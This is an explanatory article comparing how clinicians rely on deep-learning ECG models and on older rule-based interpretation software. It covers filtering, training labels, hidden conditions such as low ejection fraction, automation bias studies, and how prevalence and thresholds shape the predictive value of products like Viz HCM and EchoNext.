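# How clinicians rely on deep-learning electrocardiogram models, compared with older rule-based software

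## How rule-based programs and neural networks turn an ECG into an output

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap, painless, and the most common heart test. Since the 1980s, hospital machines have printed a computer's interpretation next to the tracing within seconds. This interpretation comes from a rule-based program that measures the waves of the ECG and applies written criteria to them, so a physician who doubts a statement can check it against the tracing. Since about 2019, neural networks have also been used to interpret ECGs. Some do the same job as the older software, while others report conditions that human readers cannot reliably see on the tracing, such as a weak heart muscle. A physician who receives such a report must decide how far to rely on it, and that depends first on how the network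 produced it.

### The tracing

A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and shows the heart from 12 viewpoints, called leads. Each lead traces a voltage difference between places on the body surface. This difference changes as heart muscle cells discharge and recover. The machine records eight leads directly and calculates the other four. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I.

A normal heartbeat begins with the P wave, a low bump that appears as the upper chambers (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a tall spike lasting about a tenth of a second, follows as the main pumping chambers (the ventricles) activate. The T wave marks their recovery. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, normally runs close to the baseline. If it rises by a set amount, usually at least 0.1 millivolts (one millimetre on standard paper), physicians suspect a STEMI, a heart attack recognised by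 ST elevation.

### From waves to a printed statement

A joint statement by three US cardiology bodies, *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), divides automated analysis into five steps: acquire and filter the signal, find the beats and form a typical one, mark where its waves begin and end, measure them, and classify the result. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes how one of the most widely used programs carries out these steps.

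Breathing makes the baseline drift, and muscle tremor and mains current add noise, so the program first filters the signal. It can safely remove very slow movement, because a heart beating 40 times a minute produces nothing slower than 0.67 cycles per second. But GE Healthcare reproduces a published example in which a cruder filter distorts the ST segment enough to make the tracing resemble a STEMI. The 12SL program avoids this by running its filter over the recording forwards and then backwards, which evens out the distortion on the two sides of each beat.

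The program finds beats by adding up a filtered signal across all 12 leads and marking a QRS complex wherever the sum crosses a threshold. It then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds to avoid counting the T wave as another beat. It groups the beats by shape and selects the group that best represents normal conduction. For each lead, it merges that group into one "median beat" by taking the middle voltage at every instant. This suppresses stray noise. For example, if five beats have voltages of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 at the same instant, their average is 26 but their median is 10.

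The program takes most measurements from this median beat. It assesses rhythm from the full ten seconds, because merging the beats erases any irregularity between them.

The program then applies its diagnostic criteria. Baxter's *Welch Allyn VERITAS with Adult and Pediatric Resting ECG Interpretation Physician’s Guide* (2025) lists a competing program's criteria in IF/THEN tables. If the heart rate is below 120 and the P wave is taller than 0.3 millivolts in any of five named leads, the machine prints "Right atrial enlargement" with the reason, "0.3 mV P wave", beneath it. If the P wave is between 0.25 and 0.3 millivolts, the machine adds "possible" to the statement. A physician can check the P wave's height with a ruler. For atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the atria quiver instead of contracting, the program requires very small or missing P waves and intervals between beats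 that do not cluster around any value, the same two signs physicians learn to look for.

The check is sometimes harder. Baxter's criteria for an old or recent heart attack rest mainly on the width of the Q wave, the first downward part of the QRS complex, but the program adjusts this width before using it. It adds one millisecond for every 30 microvolts of the Q wave's depth, subtracts one for every 120 microvolts of the upward wave that follows, corrects for the width of the whole complex, and subtracts up to ten more if the patient is young. An adjusted width of 35 milliseconds can then produce "Probable anterior infarct", with "35 ms Q wave" as the printed reason, and a physician who measures that Q wave on paper may well get a different number. Hospitals can also turn off the reason lines. In GE Healthcare's system, the printed tracing may be smoother than the data behind the statement,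 because the program always analyses the full range of frequencies, whatever filter the user has chosen for the printout.

Outsiders cannot inspect the measuring software's code. In *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023) compared 12SL with a program from the University of Glasgow; together, the two run on millions of devices. The programs agreed well on most standard intervals and amplitudes but less well on small secondary waves. Kligfield and colleagues had warned that differences between programs can be large enough to change the diagnosis, and said that a physician must still review every computer interpretation. Even without access to the code, the physician can compare the program's statement with the waves.

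Rule-based programs are still in use. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform*, published in August 2026, describes a new device with a rule-based engine at its core. Rule-based programs and neural networks also overlap somewhat, since GE Healthcare has offered a network-based tool for acute coronary disease as an option within its rule-based 12SL program since 2011.

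### From raw signal to flag

An AI-ECG model is a neural network trained on many ECGs to predict a diagnosis or another test's finding. Its input is the signal itself. Attia, Harmon and colleagues calculate in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram* that a ten-second, 12-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 60,000 numbers. The network passes these numbers through layers of simple calculations, each multiplying its inputs by adjustable weights and applying another function to the result. The final output is a single score between 0 and 1.

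Most AI-ECG models are convolutional networks. Their early layers consist of small filters that slide along the signal and respond strongly wherever its shape matches their weights. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The filters' weights are learned during training rather than chosen by engineers. The computer repeatedly compares the network's score for an ECG with a known answer, called the label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same ECG always produces the same score.

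A historical example is the model for detecting low ejection fraction that a team at the Mayo Clinic published in 2019. Ejection fraction (EF) is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and a low value is a sign of a weak heart muscle. Clinicians usually measure EF with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. The team took paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients and labelled each pair by whether the EF was 35% or lower.

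*External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's design. The software cuts the ten-second recording into two-second pieces that overlap by one second. Six convolutional layers process each lead separately, and another combines all the leads. Two further layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer, turn the result into a score. The network never forms a median beat or measures a QRS complex, so it has no measurement comparable to a "0.3 mV P wave" to print as the reason for its score.

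Physicians often see a yes-or-no output instead of the score. The developers choose a threshold, and any score at or above it produces a flag, which means the condition is suspected. The Mayo team set the threshold at 0.256.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. The Mayo model had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7% in a separate group of patients, whose number *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology* gives as 52,870. Its area under the curve (AUC), which covers all possible thresholds, was 0.93. The AUC can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with low EF scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

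A lower threshold catches more sick people but raises more false alarms, and the difference can be large. In a 2021 study, Attia and colleagues ran the unchanged model on 4,277 adults from the general population of two Russian cities, only 26 of whom had an EF of 35% or lower. At the Mayo threshold, the model flagged 3% of participants and caught seven of the 26, a sensitivity of 26.9%. At a threshold of 0.0163, it caught 22 but flagged 36% of everyone tested, and specificity fell from 97.4% to 64.2%. The team picked the second threshold using the same data, which makes it look better than it is, and with only 26 cases every estimate of sensitivity is imprecise. The AUC was also lower than at Mayo, at 0.82. The Russian participants were younger and healthier than Mayo's patients, and their ECGs came from different machines. The team could not tell whether signal processing or the echocardiograms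 had caused the loss of performance.

The same data show why accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is a poor measure of performance for rare conditions. At the Mayo threshold, the model was 97.0% accurate in Russia, but a model that never flagged anyone would have been 99.4% accurate.

The two kinds of software also handle unsuitable ECGs differently. Baxter's program skips its test for an anterior heart attack if it detects swapped arm electrodes or a paced heartbeat, and for some recordings it prints that no further interpretation is possible. Attia and colleagues point out in their review that a network returns a score for any 60,000 numbers unless someone builds a separate quality check in front of it. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) summarises a European validation of a low-EF model, which performed worse in patients with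 a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. A physician who sees only a "yes" or "no" can't tell from it that the model performs worse in such patients.

### What the label makes possible

The label a network is trained on matters more than its complexity in setting it apart from a rule-based program. People who write rules draw them from textbooks and the habits of experienced readers, so a rule-based program mostly reports what a good reader would look for. A network trained on cardiologists' readings is much the same, because its labels also record what people saw on the tracing.

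A label from another test removes that limit. The Mayo team needed only enough patients who had had both tests, because training could find whatever in the signal was associated with a low EF without anyone knowing what a weak heart muscle looks like on an ECG. In the same way, an angiogram (an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries) can supply labels for blocked arteries, and a blood test can supply them for potassium.

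Rfixed rules have also been used to detect low EF. Attia and colleagues cite an earlier score based on six ECG findings, which had a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 95% in a study of 10,782 patients. Low EF therefore leaves some visible traces on the ECG, but not enough for a reader to find most cases. The score and the network were tested on different populations, so their results can't be compared directly. But a score that misses more than half of cases is little use for screening, and no such score came into wide use.

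Labels taken from another test include that test's errors. In the Russian study, two standard ways of calculating EF from the echocardiogram agreed so poorly (an R-squared of 0.3) that the team dropped one. A yes-or-no label also puts patients with EFs of 35% and 36% in different categories, though their hearts hardly differ. Some of a model's apparent mistakes will therefore come from errors in the label or from where the cutoff falls.

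By 2026 researchers had applied the same method to many conditions. Shaulian and colleagues list thickened heart muscle, diseased valves, high blood pressure in the lungs, abnormal potassium, anaemia and sepsis, among others, and also cover models that estimate a patient's risk of death. They consider the evidence for low EF the most mature. Much of the other evidence comes from looking back at stored records.

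### Which outputs a physician can check

For physicians, the useful distinction is whether anyone can confirm the output by looking at the ECG. Whether the software is a rule-based program or a neural network does not fully determine this.

A physician can check a reading of "atrial fibrillation" by looking for P waves and a regular beat on the tracing, whether a rule or a network produced it. Some newer networks replace the rules for this sort of ordinary reading. One example in *Cardiology AI* (2026), a survey by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, is AliveCor's Corvair Monza, which produces a first reading of resting 12-lead ECGs for a clinician to review. Innolitics considers the algorithm in such products new, but not the medical use, and the US Food and Drug Administration typically clears them under the same product codes as the older software.

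An alert for a blocked coronary artery is harder to check when the ECG lacks classic ST elevation. Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked coronary artery, whether or not the ST segment meets the millimetre criteria for STEMI. When it does not, readers with special training can often recognise the blockage from subtler changes, but a physician without that training may see nothing wrong. Whether the physician on duty can check the alert therefore depends on their training.

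Low EF is a hidden condition, meaning that a model can detect it from an ECG but human readers cannot reliably see it there, even if they study the tracing for longer. Clinicians have to confirm it with another test, normally an echocardiogram.

Physicians can recognise atrial fibrillation on an ECG recorded during the arrhythmia, but the Mayo group also trained a network to detect the intermittent form from ECGs recorded while the rhythm was normal. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* reports a training set of nearly 650,000 ECGs. When this model flags a patient, the physician cannot see the arrhythmia on the tracing. A second ECG taken straight away may not settle the question, because the arrhythmia may still be absent.

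### The vocabulary of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct ones. Automation bias describes how a physician reaches a decision, while the other two terms describe how the decision compares with the truth. For example, a physician who signs off a correct "atrial fibrillation" without looking at the tracing shows automation bias, though it causes no harm. A physician who studies the tracing carefully and then overrules a correct statement shows underreliance without automation bias.

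These terms are easiest to apply when the tracing can settle the question, because the physician can start by checking the tracing. To check a low-EF flag, the physician has to look through the patient's symptoms, history and earlier tests. Usually no one knows whether the physician relied on the flag too much or too little until someone performs an echocardiogram, which may never happen if the physician dismisses the flag.

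## What reliance on rule-based software showed, and which parts depend on a readable tracing

Most research on how physicians rely on ECG software concerns rule-based programs. In these studies, experienced cardiologists could re-read the tracings afterwards and determine whether the program or the physician had been right. The physicians accepted many of the programs' errors but also corrected many, largely by looking at the waves. They cannot do that for a condition they can't see in the tracing, so only some of the older findings can apply to such conditions.

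### Wrong diagnoses in an experiment

Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 ECG readings by fellows (doctors in specialist training). When an ECG came with a wrong automated diagnosis, accuracy fell by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and by 58.95% among fellows in other specialties.

The readings appear to come from an experiment in Brno, in the Czech Republic. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, describes it in more detail. Fifteen cardiology fellows and 15 others each read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round they saw no suggested diagnosis. In another they saw one suggestion per ECG, and the researchers had deliberately made half of these wrong. In the last round they chose from four suggestions, one of which was always right.

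Cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of the correct single suggestions and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other group accepted 87.5% and 42.3%. With so few readers, the difference in how often the groups accepted wrong suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Accepting wrong suggestions doesn't account for every mistake, since a fellow could reject one and then write down another wrong diagnosis.

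Wrong suggestions lowered cardiology fellows' confidence even when the fellows rejected them and answered correctly. Their confidence then averaged 7.76 out of 10, compared with 8.40 when they were right and the suggestion agreed with them. In general, confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy.

The fellows did best in the round with four suggested diagnoses, and Novotny and colleagues recommend that manufacturers consider printing several. But the fellows were seeing those ECGs for the third time, and a real program's list may not include the correct diagnosis.

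The experiment was harsher than practice because the program was wrong half the time, which no hospital would accept, and the fellows knew nothing about the patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues that found smaller effects among internal medicine residents. A correct computer reading raised the share of ECGs they read correctly from 53% to 68%, and an incorrect one lowered it from 57% to 48%. If those effects held everywhere, computer readings would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 62% of them were wrong.

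### Errors that reached patients

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of them (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the error. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the rhythm and anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Forty-three received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the false reading.

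Later writers have not always reported this study accurately. In *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an editorial on automation bias, Bittencourt (2025) writes that more than two-thirds of the false atrial fibrillation readings in the 2004 study went uncorrected. Bogun and colleagues reported 24%, so physicians corrected about three-quarters of the errors.

Physicians in Swedish primary care caught fewer of the software's errors than those in the hospital study. Lindow and colleagues checked 988 ECGs that the University of Glasgow program had labelled atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder, and found 89 labels (9.0%) wrong. The physician's own reading was on file for 77 of these, and the physician had corrected 41 (53%) and accepted 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though none had a major bleed. Cardiologists were consulted in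 nine cases, and their readings led to the right diagnosis in all nine. This fits the idea that less expert readers defer more to the software, but the hospital and primary care studies also used different programs and different patients.

In one of the Swedish errors, the program mistook regular ripples on the tracing for flutter waves. The ripples were missing from lead I, which compares only the two arms, so anyone who knows how the leads work can see on the printout that they came from a moving left leg.

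### How often physicians change the report

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12SL program's report with the physician's final version for 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports during everyday review, which covered all kinds of ECG statements.

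That figure is not an error rate, because any difference in the text counted as a change, whether the physician had replaced the diagnosis or only reworded it, and nobody checked who was right. The sample also left out reports that no physician had reviewed, and about half of it came from eight very busy readers.

Physicians deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. Across all terms related to poor blood supply to the heart, they made 7,290 deletions and only 869 additions. The program may overcall these conditions. Physicians may also delete more than they add because a printed statement prompts them to check it and a missing one does not. They did add some findings the program had missed, however. The number of reports mentioning a ventricular pacemaker rose from 446 to 2,036 after review.

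The share of changed reports fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, with a peak of 47.6% in between. Chiu and colleagues suggest that newer versions of the software needed less correction. Growing trust in the software would have produced the same trend, and the data can't separate the two explanations without a check on whether the physician or the software was right. The share of changed reports also didn't rise or fall steadily with experience. Physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%.

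### Why review works

Review can remove errors and it can also add them. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reader corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reader wrongly overturns. Then:

error after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader corrects 60% of its errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the reader fixes 60 of them, leaving 40. The reader also wrongly overturns 18 of the 900 correct outputs. The total is 58 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.8%.

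A correction rate of 60% is realistic for a rhythm that clinicians can see on the tracing. In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019) looked at ECGs on which the rule-based Veritas program got atrial fibrillation wrong. Physicians who reviewed the program's readings corrected 62% of them.

Good values for *w*, the share of correct outputs that readers overturn, are much harder to find. Bogun's and Lindow's teams checked physicians' responses only where the computer was wrong, so they counted the errors that review removed but not the ones it added. Because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, review reduces total errors only if *c*, the share of wrong outputs that readers overturn, divided by *w* is greater than (1 − *e*) divided by *e*. With a program that is wrong 10% of the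 time, the reader must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. In the Swedish study, wrongly rejecting about 5% of the true atrial fibrillation and flutter readings would have cancelled out the physicians' corrections.

The Brno experiment gives a rough estimate of both quantities. Cardiology fellows rejected 69.3% of wrong suggestions and 10.4% of correct ones. If they behaved the same way with a program that was wrong 10% of the time, their review would raise the error rate to at least 12.4%. Review by the other fellows would raise it to at least 15.5%. Fellows would probably reject fewer correct outputs from a better program, so these numbers are not a forecast for a hospital. Still, a reader who is fairly good at spotting errors can make the overall result worse by also rejecting correct outputs.

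*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advice in which the same thing happened. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They were somewhat more likely to reject advice when it was wrong (39%) than when it was correct (28%), but the error rate still rose from the AI's 25% to at least 36%.

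The formula assumes that a reader who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right answer. This is true of a yes-or-no flag, but not when there are many possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected a wrong AI suggestion on a difficult question gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

### When the tracing gives no grounds

For a hidden condition, wrong and correct outputs look alike on the tracing, so without other information the reader overturns the same share of each. Call that share *r*. Since *c* and *w* both equal *r*, the formula becomes:

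error after review = *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*)

If a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 tracings and the physician overturns 5% of its outputs at random, the physician corrects 5 errors but introduces 45 new ones. The error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Overturning 10% at random raises it to 18%. A general warning to "question the computer" is sensible for a physician who can read the answer on the tracing, but it only adds errors when the physician can't and has no other evidence.

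Overturning a model's outputs at random lowers the error rate if more than half of those outputs are wrong, as can happen with positive flags for a rare condition. A physician who dismissed all such flags would make fewer errors overall but would miss every patient the model had found. The formula counts a missed weak heart and an unnecessary echocardiogram as one error each, though few physicians would consider them equally serious.

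Physicians usually know more about a patient than the ECG shows. This can give them good reason to doubt the model, such as when a patient flagged for low EF had a normal echocardiogram last month, or when a patient the model didn't flag has swollen legs, worsening breathlessness and an old heart attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that such evidence leads physicians to overturn 20 of the 100 wrong outputs and only 5 of the 900 correct ones. The error rate then falls from 10% to 8.5%. Even a modest correction rate therefore helps if physicians overturn outputs only for strong reasons.

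Each of these sources has gaps. Heart function can change after an echocardiogram, and breathlessness has many causes. The history may also help least where a model is most useful, in patients who have no symptoms to report. *The Emerging Role of Artificial Intelligence in Heart Failure* notes that AI-ECG models can detect a weak left ventricle in such patients. A physician can also use the history to decide which part of the tracing to re-examine, but this helps only if the condition is visible there.

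Less skilled readers can have much the same problem even when an abnormality is visible. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which median accuracy in reading ECGs was 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists.

### Which findings carry over

Every entry for hidden conditions in the last column below is inferred from studies of other tasks or from the definition of a hidden condition.

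| Finding | Evidence from rule-based ECG programs or other tasks | Expectation for hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians accept many wrong outputs | Measured, in experiments and in practice | Inferred: should carry over |
| Less expert readers accept more of them | Measured, but the difference in acceptance in Brno could be chance | Inferred: should carry over, perhaps more weakly |
| Physicians correct errors by re-reading the tracing | Measured, in practice | Inferred: cannot carry over |
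| Higher accuracy increases deference | Measured in other monitoring tasks; only argued for ECGs | Inferred: plausible |

Clinicians' deference to rule-based software should carry over to deep-learning models because its likely causes have little to do with the tracing. Bittencourt lists three: people assume that machines don't make mistakes, accepting an output is easier than working out the answer themselves, and people rely more on systems they don't fully understand. The last probably applies more to a neural network than to a program that prints "0.3 mV P wave", but only experiments in which clinicians see incorrect network outputs can test this.

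The effect of expertise is less certain. Cardiologists' advantage over other physicians comes partly from their skill in reading ECGs, which doesn't help them check a low-EF flag. They also know more about which patients tend to have weak hearts, so they should keep some advantage, but it may be smaller.

Bittencourt also argues that more accurate systems may increase automation bias because physicians see them as more reliable, but the editorial contains no measurements of this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* offers some support from research on people who monitor automated systems. It cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, and one in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower. However, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is,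 possibly because they expected it to be perfect.

More deference does not necessarily mean more errors overall. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and the physician accepts every result, 2% of the final results are wrong, compared with 5.8% in the earlier example of careful review. But nobody catches those errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, and therefore excludes blanket acceptance of an accurate system.

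Physicians' trust in a low-EF model will also depend on which of its errors they see. If they follow up a false flag with an echocardiogram, they learn that the model was wrong, but they may not find out for years, if ever, that it missed a weak heart. They could therefore come to trust its flags too little and its negative results too much, even if its accuracy never changed.

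## What a positive or negative flag is worth in a given patient group

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a model performs on people whose diagnosis is already known, but a physician who receives a flag doesn't yet know the diagnosis. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive outputs that are correct in a given population, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative outputs that are correct. Both depend on prevalence, the share of the population that has the condition, so the same model's flag can be probably right in one clinic and probably wrong in another.

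### From sensitivity to predictive value

Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. A share *ps* of the population has the condition and gets a flag. A share (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) does not have it and gets a flag anyway. So:

PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

NPV = (1 − *p*)*t* / ((1 − *p*)*t* + *p*(1 − *s*))

The value of a positive flag depends heavily on how common the disease is in the patients tested. Viz HCM, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed onto the market, looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* gives a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%. At a prevalence of 0.2%, it gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 13.7%, meaning that about one in seven flagged patients would have HCM.

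Among 100,000 people at that prevalence, 200 have HCM, and the model flags 137 of them. It also flags 0.9% of the other 99,800, or 898 people, so 137 of its 1,035 flags (13.2%) are correct. The official figure is slightly higher because the specificity was slightly better before rounding (25 false flags among 2,905 patients). In the test sample, 9.1% of patients had HCM, and 199 of the 224 flags were correct, a PPV of 88.8%.

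EchoNext is designed to detect structural heart disease, which includes weak ventricles, diseased valves and high pressure in the lungs. Innolitics' *EchoNext* (2026) reproduces the manufacturer's summary for the FDA, which reports a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 75.2%. All the patients in the study had received an echocardiogram ordered in ordinary care, and 34.8% of them had structural heart disease. The PPV was 61.6%. At a prevalence of 5%, the formula gives a PPV of 13.5%. Out of 1,000 people at that prevalence, the model would flag 37 of the 50 with the disease and 236 of the 950 without it.

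| Model and group | Chance of disease before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viz HCM at 0.2% prevalence | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.06% |
| Viz HCM, test sample | 9.1% | 88.8% | 3.1% |
| EchoNext at 5% prevalence | 5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| EchoNext, test sample | 34.8% | 61.6% | 15.4% |

The first and third rows have almost the same PPV, but a Viz HCM flag is much stronger evidence of disease than an EchoNext flag. A flag multiplies the odds of disease (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) by *s*/(1 − *t*), which is about 79 for Viz HCM and only about 3 for EchoNext. Most Viz HCM flags are wrong because the disease is rare, while most EchoNext flags at 5% prevalence are wrong because the model flags a quarter of people without the disease.

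A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/*t*, which is roughly a third for both models. Viz HCM's NPV at 0.2% prevalence is 99.94%, which sounds like proof of health, but 99.8% of those people were free of the disease before anyone tested them. The model still misses almost a third of patients with HCM. The FDA therefore requires a warning that users should not rely on the absence of a flag to rule out follow-up. (Its summary also says that the specificity is high enough to address the risk of false negatives, but that risk depends on sensitivity.)

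EchoNext can also label a specific disease when it flags a patient, but these labels are much less reliable than the main flag. In the test sample, 11.8% of its labels for aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve at the heart's exit) and 34.8% of its labels for a weak left ventricle were correct. The manufacturer also estimated PPV at lower prevalences for two labels. For leaking valves, PPV would fall from 42.2% in the test sample to 16.0% in a group where 5% had the condition.

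These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes, but they often change too. Viz HCM's sensitivity ranged from 57.5% to 73.9% across three Massachusetts hospitals. In the Russian study of the Mayo low-EF model, sensitivity at the original threshold fell to less than a third of its earlier value. EchoNext, by contrast, may do better in a new population than the calculations assume. SciTechDaily reports that EchoNext's developers ran the model on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, and it marked 9% as high-risk. With a specificity of 75.2%, it would have flagged about a quarter of them even if all were healthy. Either the developers used a stricter threshold for this group or the model raises fewer false alarms in healthier people. In both cases, the 13.5% calculated above would be too low for these patients.

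### Where to set the threshold

A threshold fixes how many missed cases a hospital accepts to avoid unneeded tests. Suppose a missed case does harm *M* and an unneeded test does harm *U*, and a patient has a probability *q* of being ill. Leaving the patient untested has an expected harm of *qM*, and testing has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*U*. Testing is better when:

*q* > *U* / (*U* + *M*)

If missing a weak heart is 19 times as bad as ordering an unneeded echocardiogram, every patient with more than a 5% chance of a weak heart should get the scan. By that standard, a flag with a PPV of 13.7% justifies an echocardiogram, even though about six out of seven such flags are wrong.

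In *Real-World Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiographic Analysis to Diagnose Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, Desai, Jadam and colleagues (2025) ran Viz HCM on the ECGs of 45,873 adults in routine care at Cleveland Clinic. At a threshold of 0.95, 66% of flags were correct, but the model found only half of the known cases. At 0.85, it flagged 1,265 patients, of whom 574 (45%) had HCM. Lowering the threshold added about two false flags for each additional patient found with HCM. True sensitivity is probably lower at both thresholds, because the team looked for new cases only among flagged patients.

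Even the 45% overstates how useful a flag would be to a physician, because 511 of the 574 flagged patients with HCM had already been diagnosed. Of the 754 flagged patients without a prior diagnosis, 63 (8.4%) turned out to have the disease, or about one new diagnosis for every 12 patients investigated.

Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* suggests the strict threshold for high-risk patients, such as those with a family history, and a looser one for lower-risk groups, such as young athletes. A missed diagnosis in an athlete could mean sudden death, which supports the looser threshold. The strict threshold is harder to justify for relatives. If 20% of a group of relatives had HCM, about 11% of those it didn't flag would still have the disease, far too many to send home without an ultrasound. For relatives, a strict threshold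 makes sense only for deciding whom to scan first.

The harm from a missed diagnosis and the follow-up to a flag differ between emergency departments and outpatient clinics. A clinic screening for low EF can usually book an echocardiogram for next week, and a patient it misses may get another ECG next year. A blocked coronary artery can destroy heart muscle within hours. *Revolutionising Acute Cardiac Care With Artificial Intelligence* describes a model for detecting such blockages with an NPV of 92.5%. About one in 13 patients with a negative result therefore had the target condition, and few emergency physicians would discharge a patient on that basis.

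In an emergency, the right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. A false alarm matters little if it only prompts a repeat ECG, but much more if it summons a team at night to put a catheter into the patient's heart arteries. An emergency department may therefore need two thresholds for the same score, a low one for watching the patient closely and a higher one for calling the team.

### Scores that are not probabilities

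A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the condition occurs, so that 20% of patients who score 0.2 have it. A high AUC doesn't guarantee this, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then underestimate risk by half.

Desai and colleagues call their cutoffs "probability thresholds", but the scores are not accurate probabilities of having HCM. Only 66% of the patients scoring 0.95 or more had the disease, when at least 95% would have if the scores were accurate probabilities. A physician shown a raw score of 0.95 could easily trust it too much.

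The scores still contain information that a positive or negative flag omits. The same figures imply that only about a third of the patients scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 had HCM, half the share in the top group, but a threshold of 0.85 gives both groups a positive flag. Similarly, a patient scoring 0.84 gets the same negative result as a patient scoring 0.01.

Calibration can recover some of this. Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients* describes a 2025 study, sponsored by the maker of Viz HCM, in which the model was run on nearly 71,000 patients and flagged 1,522. Cardiologists reviewed the flagged patients' records to establish who had HCM. The researchers then used logistic regression to fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. A physician can then tell a patient "you have about a 60 percent chance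 of having HCM" and see the most likely cases first.

The study covered only flagged patients, so its results don't show what a score below the threshold means. The researchers warned against using the probabilities to drop lower-risk patients from review, and said the method might not work elsewhere.

A score that means a 60% chance of disease in one clinic might not mean the same in another, partly because prevalence may differ. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5. In a clinic where the odds of disease are a tenth as high, the same score would mean odds of 0.15, or a 13% chance, even if the ECGs of sick and healthy people looked exactly the same in both places. Each hospital would need to check the conversion from score to probability against its own patients. Lee et al. (2026) recalibrated a low-EF model for each patient, which improved its accuracy and made it more consistent across patients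 with different illnesses.

### Choosing whom to screen

Another way to raise PPV is to run the same model only on patients at high risk. In *TARGET-AI*, Oikonomou, Batinica and colleagues use health records to select these patients. One network, trained on 118 million coded events from 159,322 people's records, summarises each patient's history and identifies those at high risk. A second, trained on 754,533 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, then reads the selected patients' ECGs. Brady (2026) reports in *Balancing AI usage in healthcare* that Oikonomou's stated aim is to help health systems decide when and how to use other AI detection tools.

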